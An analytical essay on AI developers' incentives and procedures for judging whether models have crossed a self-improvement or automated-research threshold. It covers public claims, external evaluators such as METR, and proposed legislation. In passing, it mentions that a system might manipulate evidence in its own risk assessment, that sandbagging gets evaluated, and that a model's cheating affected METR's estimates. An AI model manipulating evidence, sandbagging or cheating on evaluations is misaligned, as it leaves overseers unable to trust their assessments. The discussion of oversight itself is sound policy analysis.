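A developer has reasons to misjudge the milestone in either direction. Customers and investors like to hear that a system outperforms the best scientists, while regulators might respond to the same claim with restrictions. "Better" is vague enough to let a developer satisfy both audiences. In September, Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quoted OpenAI as writing that "fully autonomous" self-improvement "is not happening today". Less than six weeks after that month ended, Altman said that AI is mostly smarter than OpenAI's smartest scientist. Both statements could be true, since a system can have better ideas than a scientist and still need people to run its projects.

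Under the error-cost rule, a company may also act too late, because it pays the whole cost of a pause but most of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on other people. If it counts only 2 of the 10 units of harm, it will wait until a crossing is 50% likely, even if its staff are entirely honest about the evidence, although society would want it to act at 10%.

One partial remedy is to make a company's public claims part of its safety assessment. If its chief executive says publicly that AI has passed the best researchers, the next risk report would have to explain why the threshold has or hasn't been crossed. Claims to investors are especially useful, because false ones carry legal risk. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its recent decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. But it believes there was some delay, because the company had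 mentioned one in its stock market prospectus.

Anthropic's policy says that at this threshold AI might do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and it calls for analysts to consider that a system could have manipulated key evidence.

### Outside checks

Outside organisations have tested AI systems' research ability less than other dangerous abilities. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, the safety document for GPT-5.5 lists two external evaluators for biology, three for cybersecurity, one for sandbagging, and none for self-improvement.

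Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. They see a report with only legally necessary redactions and can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic has to get this review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. So if the company wrongly decides that no model has crossed the threshold, it doesn't have to call in the reviewers who might have corrected the mistake, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

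In September 2026, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman publicly supported the idea, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reported later that month that the industry had not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation. The same month, OpenAI proposed common measures of self-improvement and rules that would trigger an immediate review, but it did not propose licensing or compulsory approval of models.

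METR's assessment of Anthropic, which began in August, before the promise, is the best evidence so far of what such access can achieve (uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* includes METR's summary in German). METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether redactions had affected them, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even with internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence. METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

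Testing by people outside the company gives even less evidence. METR considered none of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and they depended heavily on how it counted cheating, so a regulator could not have based a decision on them.

The promise of embedded evaluators could become law. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes for legislation include evaluators with "employee-like access", testing, auditing and a speed limit on self-improvement. In Illinois, audit duties for AI developers begin in 2028. Lifland and his co-authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the first auditors will be checking decisions that the companies have already made.
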